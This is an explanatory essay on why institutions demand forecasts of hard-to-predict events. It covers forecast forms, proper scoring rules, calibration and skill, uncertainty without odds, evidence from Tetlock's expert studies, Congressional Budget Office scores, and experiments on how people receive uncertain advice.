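# Institutional demand for forecasts of unforecastable events, and the role of AI

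## What a forecast is and how it is judged

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet. Governments ask for forecasts of epidemics and wars, companies ask for forecasts of sales, and the press asks for forecasts of almost anything. They usually want one number. Sometimes forecasters can supply a good one. For example, they have decades of checked results for forecasts of the next day's rain. Institutions also ask about many events that nobody has shown any ability to predict, and they usually get an answer. Language models can now answer too, in seconds and on any subject.

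The economist Kenneth Arrow served as a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces from 1942 to 1946 (Levin and Dixit, 2023, *Kenneth Joseph Arrow*). He recalled that some officers there had to forecast the weather a month ahead during the Second World War. Arrow and his fellow statisticians checked the forecasts and found them no better than numbers drawn at random. The forecasters agreed and asked their superiors to relieve them of the duty. In the financial historian Peter Bernstein's version, reproduced in Advisor Perspectives' *Planning Advice from Nobel Laureate Kenneth Arrow* (2018), the reply was that the Commanding General was "well aware that the forecasts are no good" but needed them "for planning purposes".

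This story is a recollection, known mostly through other people's retellings. Bernstein probably found it in Arrow's 1992 essay "I Know a Hawk from a Handsaw", which is listed in the bibliography of *Against the Gods*. An encyclopedia entry, *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)*, tells it differently. In that version, the task was to forecast the number of rainy days in combat areas, the junior officers themselves wrote to the general to suggest disbanding the group, and the general's secretary replied six months later. The National WWII Museum's *Early Life*, a summary of its interview with Arrow, adds that Arrow only checked forecasts and never made them. None of these accounts gives the figures from the test, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence about wartime meteorology. In a 1995 interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Weather Economics and Ken Arrow* (2014),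 Arrow said meteorology had taught him that being "an actual science was no guarantee of exactness".

The statisticians could make their complaint because they could tell a good forecast from a bad one. Doing so requires a forecast that somebody can check and a rule for checking it.

### The forms a forecast can take

A forecaster might be asked how many people in a certain country will die of a new epidemic disease by 31 December of next year. Five kinds of answer follow, with imaginary figures.

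| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | 40,000 deaths |
| Range | An 80% chance of between 10,000 and 150,000 deaths |
| Distribution | 10% for fewer than 10,000; 40% for 10,000–40,000; 30% for 40,000–100,000; 10% for 100,000–150,000; 10% for more than 150,000 |
| Probability of passing a threshold | A 20% chance of more than 100,000 deaths |
| Projection | 300,000 deaths, if nobody changes their behaviour and no vaccine arrives |

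A point forecast is a single value with no range or probability attached. The range, the distribution and the threshold probability are all probability forecasts, because each states a chance. The distribution gives the most information, and a reader can work out the other forecasts from it. For example, adding the top two bands gives the 20% chance of passing 100,000. A reader can't work out the distribution from the point forecast of 40,000 alone.

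A projection describes what would happen if given assumptions held, not whether they will hold, though people often read projections as forecasts. If people do change their behaviour and 60,000 die, the projection may still have been sound.

Even a point forecast of 40,000 is ambiguous. In the distribution above, 40,000 is the median, so the toll is as likely to be above it as below it. The average is much higher. If tolls in the top band average 400,000 and tolls in each other band average the middle of the band, the overall average is about 84,000, and about half of that comes from outcomes that together have a 10% chance. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore appear to disagree, because one reports the median of 40,000 and the other reports the average of 84,000.

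Most firms work with point forecasts, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on business forecasting. The chapter shows how to turn a point forecast into a range when the method's past errors are known. If the forecast is 500 units and past errors have a standard deviation of 20, a bell-shaped distribution around 500 gives a 95% range of about 461 to 539. Ranges calculated this way are often too narrow because they leave out the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong model or that conditions will change.

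*Choice under uncertainty* argues that the usual defence of single-number forecasts confuses the forecast with the decision. The defence is that a plan needs one number, such as a ship's load or a hospital's bed count. In the paper's example, a baker expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so the baker loses 10 cents on each unsold bagel and forgoes $1.40 of profit on each bagel he is short. He does best to bake enough to meet demand on about 93% of days (1.40 divided by 1.50), which comes to 618 bagels. This plan is a single number, but to calculate it the baker needs the standard deviation and the two losses as well as the point forecast.

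### Fixing the question

A forecast also needs a date and a way to settle who was right. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the event it is about. Resolution means using what happened to settle the question, so that forecasts can be scored.

In October 2005, when H5N1 bird flu was infecting people who handled poultry, researchers asked a group of specialists how likely the virus was to become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years. They defined "efficient" as able to pass through at least two generations of human infection. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, the public health experts mostly put the chance at around 10%, while technology experts, who were laymen on this subject, put it higher.

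Without that precision, a forecast can mean almost anything. A 1951 American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession of intelligence analysis, asked colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

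To arrive at a figure such as 10%, forecasters commonly start with a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar enough to learn from, and the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in that class. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957 and 1968, three in the hundred years before the survey. On that record, the chance of one beginning in any three-year period was about 9%. But the survey was about one strain of virus. A forecaster who used all the bird flu strains known to have infected people as the class would get a different base rate, and the data do not determine which class to use.

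### Scoring a probability

Anyone can score a point forecast by its distance from the outcome, but probabilities are harder to score. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra ask whether a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain was in error if it rains.

The standard way round this is to give every forecast a score and to judge the forecaster by the average. The best-known rule bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For an event that either happens or does not, write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* = 1 if the event happens and *o* = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

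(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a certain forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Raising a forecast from 70% to 95% improves the score by 0.0875 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.4125 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% should therefore expect a worse score from reporting 95%.

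The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let *q* be the probability that the forecaster truly believes, and *p* the one they state. With chance *q* the event happens and they score (1 − *p*)²; with chance 1 − *q* it does not and they score *p*². By their own lights, then, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term depends only on *q*, so the stated forecast doesn't affect it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is never negative and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so stating one's true belief gives the lowest expected score. For someone who believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.2725 for saying 95%.

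A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and even a simple rule can lack it. Suppose a tournament penalised forecasters by the distance between *p* and *o*, without squaring it. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Forecasters would do best to round their forecasts to 0% or 100%, so the organisers would not learn the probabilities they actually believed.

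A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts in expectation, and so on average over many questions. On a single question with a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 95% has a 70% chance of outscoring one who says 70%. If only one question counts, or only first place wins a prize, exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of beating the others.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also proper. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 3.0 for a 95% forecast of an event that does not happen, 4.6 for a 99% forecast and 6.9 for a 99.9% forecast. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset, whereas the Brier penalty for the same error is 1.

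The choice between the two rules matters most for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If the disaster happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. If it does not happen, as is likely, their scores differ by no more than about 0.01 under either rule. Both rules also assume that the forecaster gives an answer, so scoring someone who may abstain requires an additional rule.

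### Skill and calibration

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Issues in Science and Technology notes that a forecaster in Oregon's Willamette Valley would often be right just by predicting rain in winter and none in summer. Skill is how much a forecaster improves on such a simple baseline. One common measure is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average Brier score to the baseline's, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect forecasts.

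Accounts of Arrow's story differ on the baseline. In Bernstein's version, the forecasts did no better than random numbers. In *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)*, the statisticians compared them with a simple hypothesis based on historical data and found no significant improvement. The historical record is harder to beat than random numbers, so failing to beat it is less of a disgrace. Instead of the forecasts, the general could have used a table of how often it had rained in each place in each month, which would have given him a distribution to plan with at no loss of accuracy.

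Calibration is agreement between the chances a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Foster and Vohra quote a definition from the statistician Philip Dawid, which is roughly that a forecaster is calibrated if, among all the days given close to a certain chance of rain, the share on which it rained matches that chance. American weather forecasters meet this standard for rain. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rains on about 70% of the occasions when these forecasters say 70%. Ranges can be checked the same way, since about 80% of a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the true value.

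Calibration does not imply skill. Imagine 100 days, 30 of them rainy. One forecaster says 30% every day. She is perfectly calibrated and her average Brier score is 0.21, but she has told her listeners nothing beyond the base rate. Another says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of them rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of them rainy. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his average score is 0.15, for a skill of about 0.29. His forecasts are better because they show discrimination, the ability to tell days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

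Judging probability forecasts requires many questions. An expert who gave H5N1 a 10% chance of spreading and one who gave it 70% could both have defended their numbers whether or not a pandemic followed. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. A full probability distribution is no easier to test, because there is only one outcome to compare it with, as *Predictability past, predictability present* observes of weather forecasts.

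The number of questions needed to test calibration depends on how fine a distinction one wants to draw. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on 20 unrelated questions. About 14 of the events should happen, but anything from 10 to 18 (50% to 90%) would be unremarkable, so the result barely distinguishes this forecaster from one whose 70% forecasts come true 55% or 85% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the unremarkable range narrows to between 68% and 72%. If the questions are related, so that one surprise upsets many forecasts together, the effective number of tests is smaller than the number of questions.

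*Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) describes a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock put more than 27,000 questions to 284 political experts over some 15 years, on subjects such as elections, coups, treaties and economic growth, and scored their answers. He compared the experts with amateurs, random guessing and simple extrapolation from past trends, and found little sign that expertise made forecasts better calibrated or more discriminating. The experts were also overconfident. One expert's forecast of one coup could not have established any of this, however wrong it turned out to be.

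## When a forecast is not warranted

Arrow's colleagues could reject the month-ahead rain forecasts because they had a batch of them to check and a baseline to check them against. The same reasoning gives a general test. A forecast is unwarranted if it is more precise or more confident than any demonstrated skill on questions of its kind supports. Anyone who claims to improve on the base rate should be able to show three things:

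1. There is a class of similar questions with known answers.
2. Some method has beaten the base rate on that class, at the same horizon.
3. The improvement is large enough to matter for the decision.

Rain in Amsterdam meets the first two conditions only at short range. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, found that it rained there on 50.6% of days between 1971 and 2008. Predicting that each day would repeat the day before was right 69.4% of the time. That record supports a forecast for tomorrow but not for a day six months away.

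Whether a better forecast is useful depends on who is using it. Suppose a farmer can spend $200 to protect a crop from a frost that would cost $1,000. Protection is worth buying when the chance of frost is above 20%. If the base rate is 5% and the best method gives chances between 2% and 12%, the farmer leaves the crop uncovered every night, with or without the forecast. For a neighbour who can protect the same crop for $80, the threshold is 8%, so the same method is useful because it can change the decision.

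If nothing beats the base rate, a forecaster who fails the test can still offer that rate, which is a warranted probability forecast as long as the process behind it is stable. Without a class of similar questions, there is no base rate. An astrologer who happens to name the right day for an earthquake has still made an unwarranted forecast, because the method has no record of success.

### Why forecasts fail the test

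Sometimes the obstacle to a forecast is pure chance. The economists Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, call a quantity *x* intrinsically unpredictable if its probability distribution is the same with or without the available information *I*, so that *D*(*x* | *I*) = *D*(*x*). Whether a quantity meets this definition depends on what information the forecaster has. Roulette is unpredictable for most gamblers, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted it well enough to use in casinos (Höltgen 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*).

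In other systems the forecaster has useful information, but small errors in it grow. Suppose a temperature reading is wrong by 0.01 degrees and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days the error is about 10 degrees and the forecast is useless. Instruments ten times more accurate would postpone that point by less than a week.

The reference class can also be missing or disputed. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the base rate since then is zero, but few people would accept zero as the chance for the next century. An AI catastrophe would have no precedent. For the spread of nuclear weapons, the difficulty is deciding which countries to count. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) counted only countries and groups that seemed plausible candidates, which gave a rate of new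 declared nuclear powers of 12% over 25 years. Counting every state, including Iceland and Fiji, would have made the rate far lower.

Even with a good class, past events may be a poor guide to future ones. Hendry and Mizon distinguish two reasons for this, which an article from the Oxford Martin School illustrates with dice. The first is instance unpredictability. A player can calculate that ten sixes in a row come up about once in 60 million tries, but can't say when the run will come. Instance unpredictability matters most for fat-tailed quantities, whose rare extreme values are so large that they dominate the average. The second is extrinsic unpredictability, in which the odds change without the player's knowledge, as when a cheat switches on a magnet that favours sixes.

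A forecaster can sometimes tell afterwards whether an extreme result was a rare outcome of the same process or a sign that the process had changed. For any distribution with finite variance, a result ten or more standard deviations from the average has a probability of at most 1 in 100. Two independent results of that size in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so a cluster of extreme results suggests that the process has changed.

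In March 2009, Hendry was teaching a course at the Bank of Japan when news arrived that Japanese exports had fallen 40% in a year. The audience expected exports to recover towards their average. Hendry's method, which adapts quickly after a shift, forecast another 40% fall for the next month, and exports were eventually down 70%. Neither his method nor the bank's models had predicted the collapse, and his method did better only once it had begun.

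Finally, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible, because people who hear them will act on them. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can still be correct when people react to it. Suppose a radio station forecasts a holiday traffic delay of *x* minutes, and some drivers stay at home in response, so the actual delay is 60 − 0.5*x* minutes. A forecast of 60 minutes would produce a delay of 30, but a forecast of 40 would be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

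To publish a forecast that stays accurate, the station has to know how drivers will react to it. If the response changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no such forecast. Suppose the police open an extra lane whenever the forecast exceeds 30 minutes, which cuts the delay from 45 minutes to 15. Every forecast of 30 minutes or less is then too low, and every higher forecast is too high. A method with an excellent record in private tests could therefore fail as soon as an institution published the forecasts or acted on them.

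### Hard cases

No one can predict the toss of a fair coin, but the odds are known. A forecast of a 50% chance of heads is therefore warranted, even though it shows no skill, while a forecast of 90% is not. A point forecast is also unwarranted if it is given without its odds. Five heads is the best guess for ten tosses, but Makridakis and Taleb calculate that it will be right only 24.6% of the time, so giving the guess alone implies more precision than anyone has.

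Earthquakes are similar, except that the odds are less certain. The US Geological Survey estimates a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay area between 2014 and 2043. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 8,600 for any given day. Seismologists can raise their estimate of the daily odds after a large earthquake, because aftershocks follow a well-studied pattern. Otherwise, no method has predicted the day of an earthquake better than the long-run rate does, so naming a day is unwarranted. The 72% estimate is harder to judge, because it comes from a model of the region's faults and can be tested only once in 30 years.

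Forecasts of the weather on a day six months ahead should be judged against the seasonal average. In Paris, the temperature on 1 January averaged 3.9°C over 108 years, but in individual years it differed from that average by as much as 13 degrees. Someone asked in July about next New Year's Day should give that average and the spread around it. Meteorologists can sometimes say in advance that a whole winter is likely to be mild, but that is a different kind of question, and those forecasts have their own track record.

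Even a close election can pass the test for a warranted forecast. Suppose one candidate leads by 1 point in the polling average, and the errors in past averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the leader has a 63% chance of winning. That forecast has a reference class and a little skill, since its expected Brier score is 0.233, slightly better than the 0.25 from giving each candidate a 50% chance. A broadcaster that names the leader as the winner instead of reporting the probability will be wrong in more than a third of such elections.

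The most awkward case is the chance that two particular countries will go to war within ten years. Suppose that 0.5% of all pairs of countries have gone to war within a decade, as have 5% of neighbours and 15% of neighbours with an active territorial dispute. The narrowest class is the most relevant but has the fewest cases. A forecaster could defend a range of 5% to 15%, but to defend a figure of 11% she would need evidence that her method of choosing a number within the range had worked before.

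### Uncertainty without odds

Some economists have argued that no probability can be found for many important events. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He needed the distinction to explain why firms make profits when, in theory, perfect competition should eliminate them. He attributed those profits to uncertainty that nobody can measure.

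John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he thought life expectancy was only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating the odds of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. Where the line falls depends partly on the methods available, and advances in weather forecasting have moved it a long way since 1937.

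Keynes also observed that people have to act anyway, and so they behave as if they had calculated the odds. For Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of subjective probability between the 1920s and the 1950s, a probability is nothing more than what such behaviour reveals. In Savage's version, the argument has four main premises:

1. Every decision under uncertainty is a choice between bets, and doing nothing is one of the bets.
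2. A rational person can rank any two bets, and the rankings are consistent: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. If two bets pay the same in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
4. Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions, along with some technical ones, chooses as if they had given every event a single probability and picked the option with the best average result. An observer can find the probability someone gives to war within ten years by offering them a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if war breaks out in that time, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The observer varies the number of red balls, and if the person has no preference between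 the bets when there are 12, their probability of war is 12%.

De Finetti added a penalty for inconsistency. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a war, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is not, will spend $1.20 and collect $1 whether or not there is a war. On this view, a probability for the price of copper in twenty years exists as soon as somebody has to sign a contract that depends on it.

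In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that don't fit the idea that people assign a single probability to every event. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the urn with the known mix. If they had a single probability for drawing red from the unknown urn, it would have to be 50%, because they don't mind which colour they bet on. They would then have no reason to prefer the urn with the known mix.

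Another of Ellsberg's examples challenges the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A and D. Choosing A over B makes sense if red is more likely than black. Since yellow pays the same under C and D, choosing D over C makes sense only if black is more likely than red. No single probability for black can explain both choices.

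Imprecise probability can explain both choices. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) sets out the standard definitions. A person keeps a set of all the distributions that the evidence allows, rather than just one. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In Ellsberg's urn, red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lower probability of winning will choose A (1/3 against 0) and D (2/3 against 1/3), as many people do. The range also distinguishes someone who knows the mix is even from someone who knows nothing about it, though both might give a 50% chance.

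Bayesians who follow Ramsey and Savage reply that people also make mistakes in arithmetic, so how people choose doesn't settle how they ought to choose. Howard Raiffa also pointed out in 1961 that a player facing the two-colour urn with the unknown mix can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. This gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix, so a player gains nothing by paying extra for the known urn.

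Bayesians can also represent ignorance without a range, through how much a probability changes in response to evidence. Suppose someone draws five red balls in a row from each urn, replacing each one. For the urn with 50 of each colour, the chance of red on the next draw is still 50%. For the other urn, a person who started out thinking every mix equally likely should raise the probability from 50% to about 86%, because they knew much less about that urn to begin with.

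Ranges also have problems. Someone has to justify the end points, and a range from 0% to 100% gives no guidance. A person whose range includes every possible starting belief can't learn from evidence, because some of those beliefs will barely change however much evidence comes in.

The Bayesian argument shows that a number can always be stated. A minister deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine has at least an implicit probability of an epidemic, and writing it down may help the minister think more clearly. But Savage's theorem is about one person's consistency. One minister can give an epidemic a 5% chance and another 80%, and both can satisfy every premise, so the theorem is no reason for anyone else to rely on either number.

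What would give them a reason is a record. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. He then proves a condition under which such numbers are useful. Take a set of events with equal stakes, and suppose the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that actually happen:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₙ

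where each *o* is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. If this holds at every level of stakes, the total benefit a decision-maker expects is the total they get, and choosing the policy with the highest expected benefit really does produce the most. An insurer whose forecasts for 1,000 similar policies add up to 30 claims can set its prices well without knowing who will claim, provided there are about 30.

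A government's errors may cancel out across many middling decisions, but it has no decisions of similar stakes to offset an error about nuclear war. This is why one-off events are so troublesome. A Bayesian could reasonably answer that a forecaster who has done well on hundreds of other questions deserves some trust on a new one, but how much depends on how well the forecaster's skill carries over, especially to longer horizons.

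### How skill changes with the horizon

Accuracy nearly always falls as the horizon lengthens, but skill, meaning a forecast's advantage over a simple baseline, can persist because the baseline gets worse too. Makridakis and Taleb report results for 4,004 data series, mostly economic and financial, from two forecasting competitions. One of the best methods extended the recent trend while letting it fade. Its average error rose from 8.7% at one period ahead to 19.2% at 18 periods. The error of a baseline that repeated the latest value with a seasonal adjustment rose from 10.2% to 22.1%. The method's error was about 15% lower than the baseline's at one period ahead and still about 13% lower at 18.

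These were point forecasts, and the longest horizon was 18 months, used only for the monthly series. Makridakis and Taleb also found that uncertainty grew faster with the horizon than statistical theory implied. A method can continue to outperform the baseline even as the range around its forecasts becomes much too narrow.

Political forecasts have a weaker record. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports the scores from Tetlock's study of 284 experts. On questions one or two years ahead, experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, and their forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes. On longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were about 16 points and 13%. Experts therefore had little skill, and less on longer questions, but still more than zero, although commentators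 often cite the study as proof that such forecasts are worthless five years out. Non-experts' forecasts also accounted for about 13% of the variation on the longer questions.

Tetlock did not design that study to bring out the experts' best work. He had promised them anonymity, and there was no public contest to win (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). A later tournament, which the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, rewarded accuracy and identified superforecasters, the top 2% of one team's participants each year. According to Open Philanthropy, roughly a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters on that team did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better than chance and about as well as they did four months before closing.

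There is very little evidence for longer horizons. The best comes from a side project of Tetlock's, which he, Karvetski and colleagues could not score until 2022. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

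| Question and horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The researchers calculated the baseline from the outcomes themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage. The nuclear weapons experts' error was still half the baseline's at 25 years. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where forecasters' skill fell from about a third at 5 years to 12% at 25.

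Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) favour Daniel Treisman's explanation in their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Building a bomb requires a few well-understood conditions, such as the technical means and a government that thinks the weapon is worth the sanctions. But borders change for many local reasons, and nobody is an expert on all of them.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' successes in spotting new ones are based on three countries. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects because forecasters stood a chance on them. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study provides some evidence that experts can forecast the spread of nuclear weapons 25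 years ahead, but almost none about long-range forecasting in general.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the experts on nuclear weapons said 5% within ten years, and the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better over the 10- and 25-year questions, at 0.01 against 0.06. This ranking depended on a single outcome, because the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years.

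The experts put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in the next hundred years at 40%. Their figures are consistent, since a constant risk of about 0.5% a year comes to 5% over a decade and 40% over a century. Savage's premises require this kind of consistency, but it is not evidence that 0.5% is right. Unless somebody uses a nuclear weapon sooner, the hundred-year forecast can't be checked until 2097.

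## Why institutions ask for a number anyway

The general in Arrow's story knew that the month-ahead weather forecasts were no good, and he wanted them anyway. Institutions use forecasts for several purposes besides learning what will happen, and a wrong forecast can still serve some of them.

| Use | What the institution needs | Does it need accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a decision | Odds good enough to show which option is better | Yes |
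| Common planning figure | A figure that every department accepts | Partly, since a large error misleads everyone at once |
| Compliance with a rule | A figure in the required form, on time | No |
| Cover against blame | A figure from a respected source | No |
| Support for a decision already made | A figure that favours the decision | No |
| Relief from anxiety | A figure that sounds sure | Not until the event |

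One forecast can serve several of these purposes. Suppose a hospital's forecaster predicts 400 flu patients this winter. The manager uses the figure to decide how many beds to open, the pharmacy and the staffing office plan around it, and the health ministry requires it in the annual plan. If 700 patients arrive, the manager can say that she prepared for the official forecast. A range of 200 to 900 would reflect the uncertainty more honestly, but it would protect her less from blame, because she would have known that 900 patients were possible and chosen not to prepare for that many.

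Two studies of American cocaine policy show how forecasts can support positions people already hold. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes how both predicted the cost of cutting consumption by 1%. In 1994, analysts at the research organisation RAND put it at $34 million for drug treatment and $783 million for control in the countries that produce cocaine. In 1997, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of disrupting the trade in and near those countries at a few tens of millions a year. The head of the White House drug office cited the RAND figures to Congress as evidence for treatment. A subcommittee chairman who had long doubted treatment as a policy held hearings on the rival study. A National Research Council committee, which Manski chaired, later concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

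### Scores at the Congressional Budget Office

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates, such as point forecasts, that the evidence is too weak to support. Some of these figures become what he calls conventional certitudes, which people generally accept as true but which may be false. His main example is the estimates that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes of how each bill would affect the federal budget.

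Congress set up the office in 1974. The founding Act requires the director to estimate the costs of each bill "to the extent practicable" for its first fiscal year and the next four, and to give the basis for the estimate. The Act does not require a single figure, but the office has read it that way, and one of its analysts, Benjamin Page, wrote in 2005 that a cost estimate "must be a single point estimate" by its nature. These point forecasts, known as scores, now usually cover ten years and have an official role in the budget process.

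Manski finds nothing in the Act that forbids the office from adding a range. But the office can't rewrite the scoring rules without the agreement of both chambers' budget committees and the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office predicted that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office expressed no uncertainty about that figure in its 25-page letter to the Speaker of the House. In March 2017 it predicted that a bill to repeal part of the same legislation would reduce deficits by $337 billion. This time it warned that the responses of states, insurers, doctors and others were hard to predict, and explained that it aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes. But it still gave no range, as Manski (2018) points out in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*.

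The errors could be large. In 1996 the economist Alan Auerbach wrote about the similar task of predicting revenue from tax changes, and said that in many cases a forecaster could honestly report double or half the official number. For the 2010 score, that would mean anything from $69 billion to $276 billion. Even this range may be too narrow, because the score was a small difference between large amounts. The new insurance coverage alone was predicted to cost $940 billion. If it had cost 15% more, and everything else had gone as forecast, the saving would have disappeared.

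The office was more open about its uncertainty over the second decade. In the same 2010 letter, it estimated that the law would reduce deficits after 2019 by between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. The director also told a congressman that yearly figures so far ahead would not be meaningful, partly because insurance coverage and doctors' habits might change. Manski observes that both could have changed soon after the law passed. The office switched from a point estimate to a range where the official budget period ended, and there is no reason to think that the forecasters' knowledge ended there too.

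Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive ranges. Holtz-Eakin also rejected the 2010 score and published his own, estimating that the legislation would increase deficits by $562 billion. The two scores differed by $700 billion, and neither included a range.

### Whether people can cope with a range

The usual defence of point forecasts is that clients can't handle anything else. When Manski presented some early work on ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." President Lyndon Johnson is said to have told an economist who offered him a forecast as a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number," though the story may be apocryphal.

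Manski doubts that intolerance of uncertainty is widespread. Psychologists associate it with generalised anxiety disorder, which surveys suggest only about 3% to 7% of people ever have. This is weak evidence on its own, since people can dislike uncertainty without having the disorder. Experiments on how people respond to uncertain advice are better evidence.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast an event after hearing from an adviser. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked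 it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

People may praise advice without following it, so Gaertig and Simmons (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, 2023) ran 12 more studies that paid participants for accurate predictions. Most of the 17,615 participants were sports fans predicting the results of upcoming games. In one study, fans predicted the total points in American football games and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Some also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The fans then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

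On average, a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. The effect went in this direction in nine of the ten sports studies and was statistically significant in five. It did not depend on whether the advice was good or random, so a range can persuade people even when the forecast is worthless.

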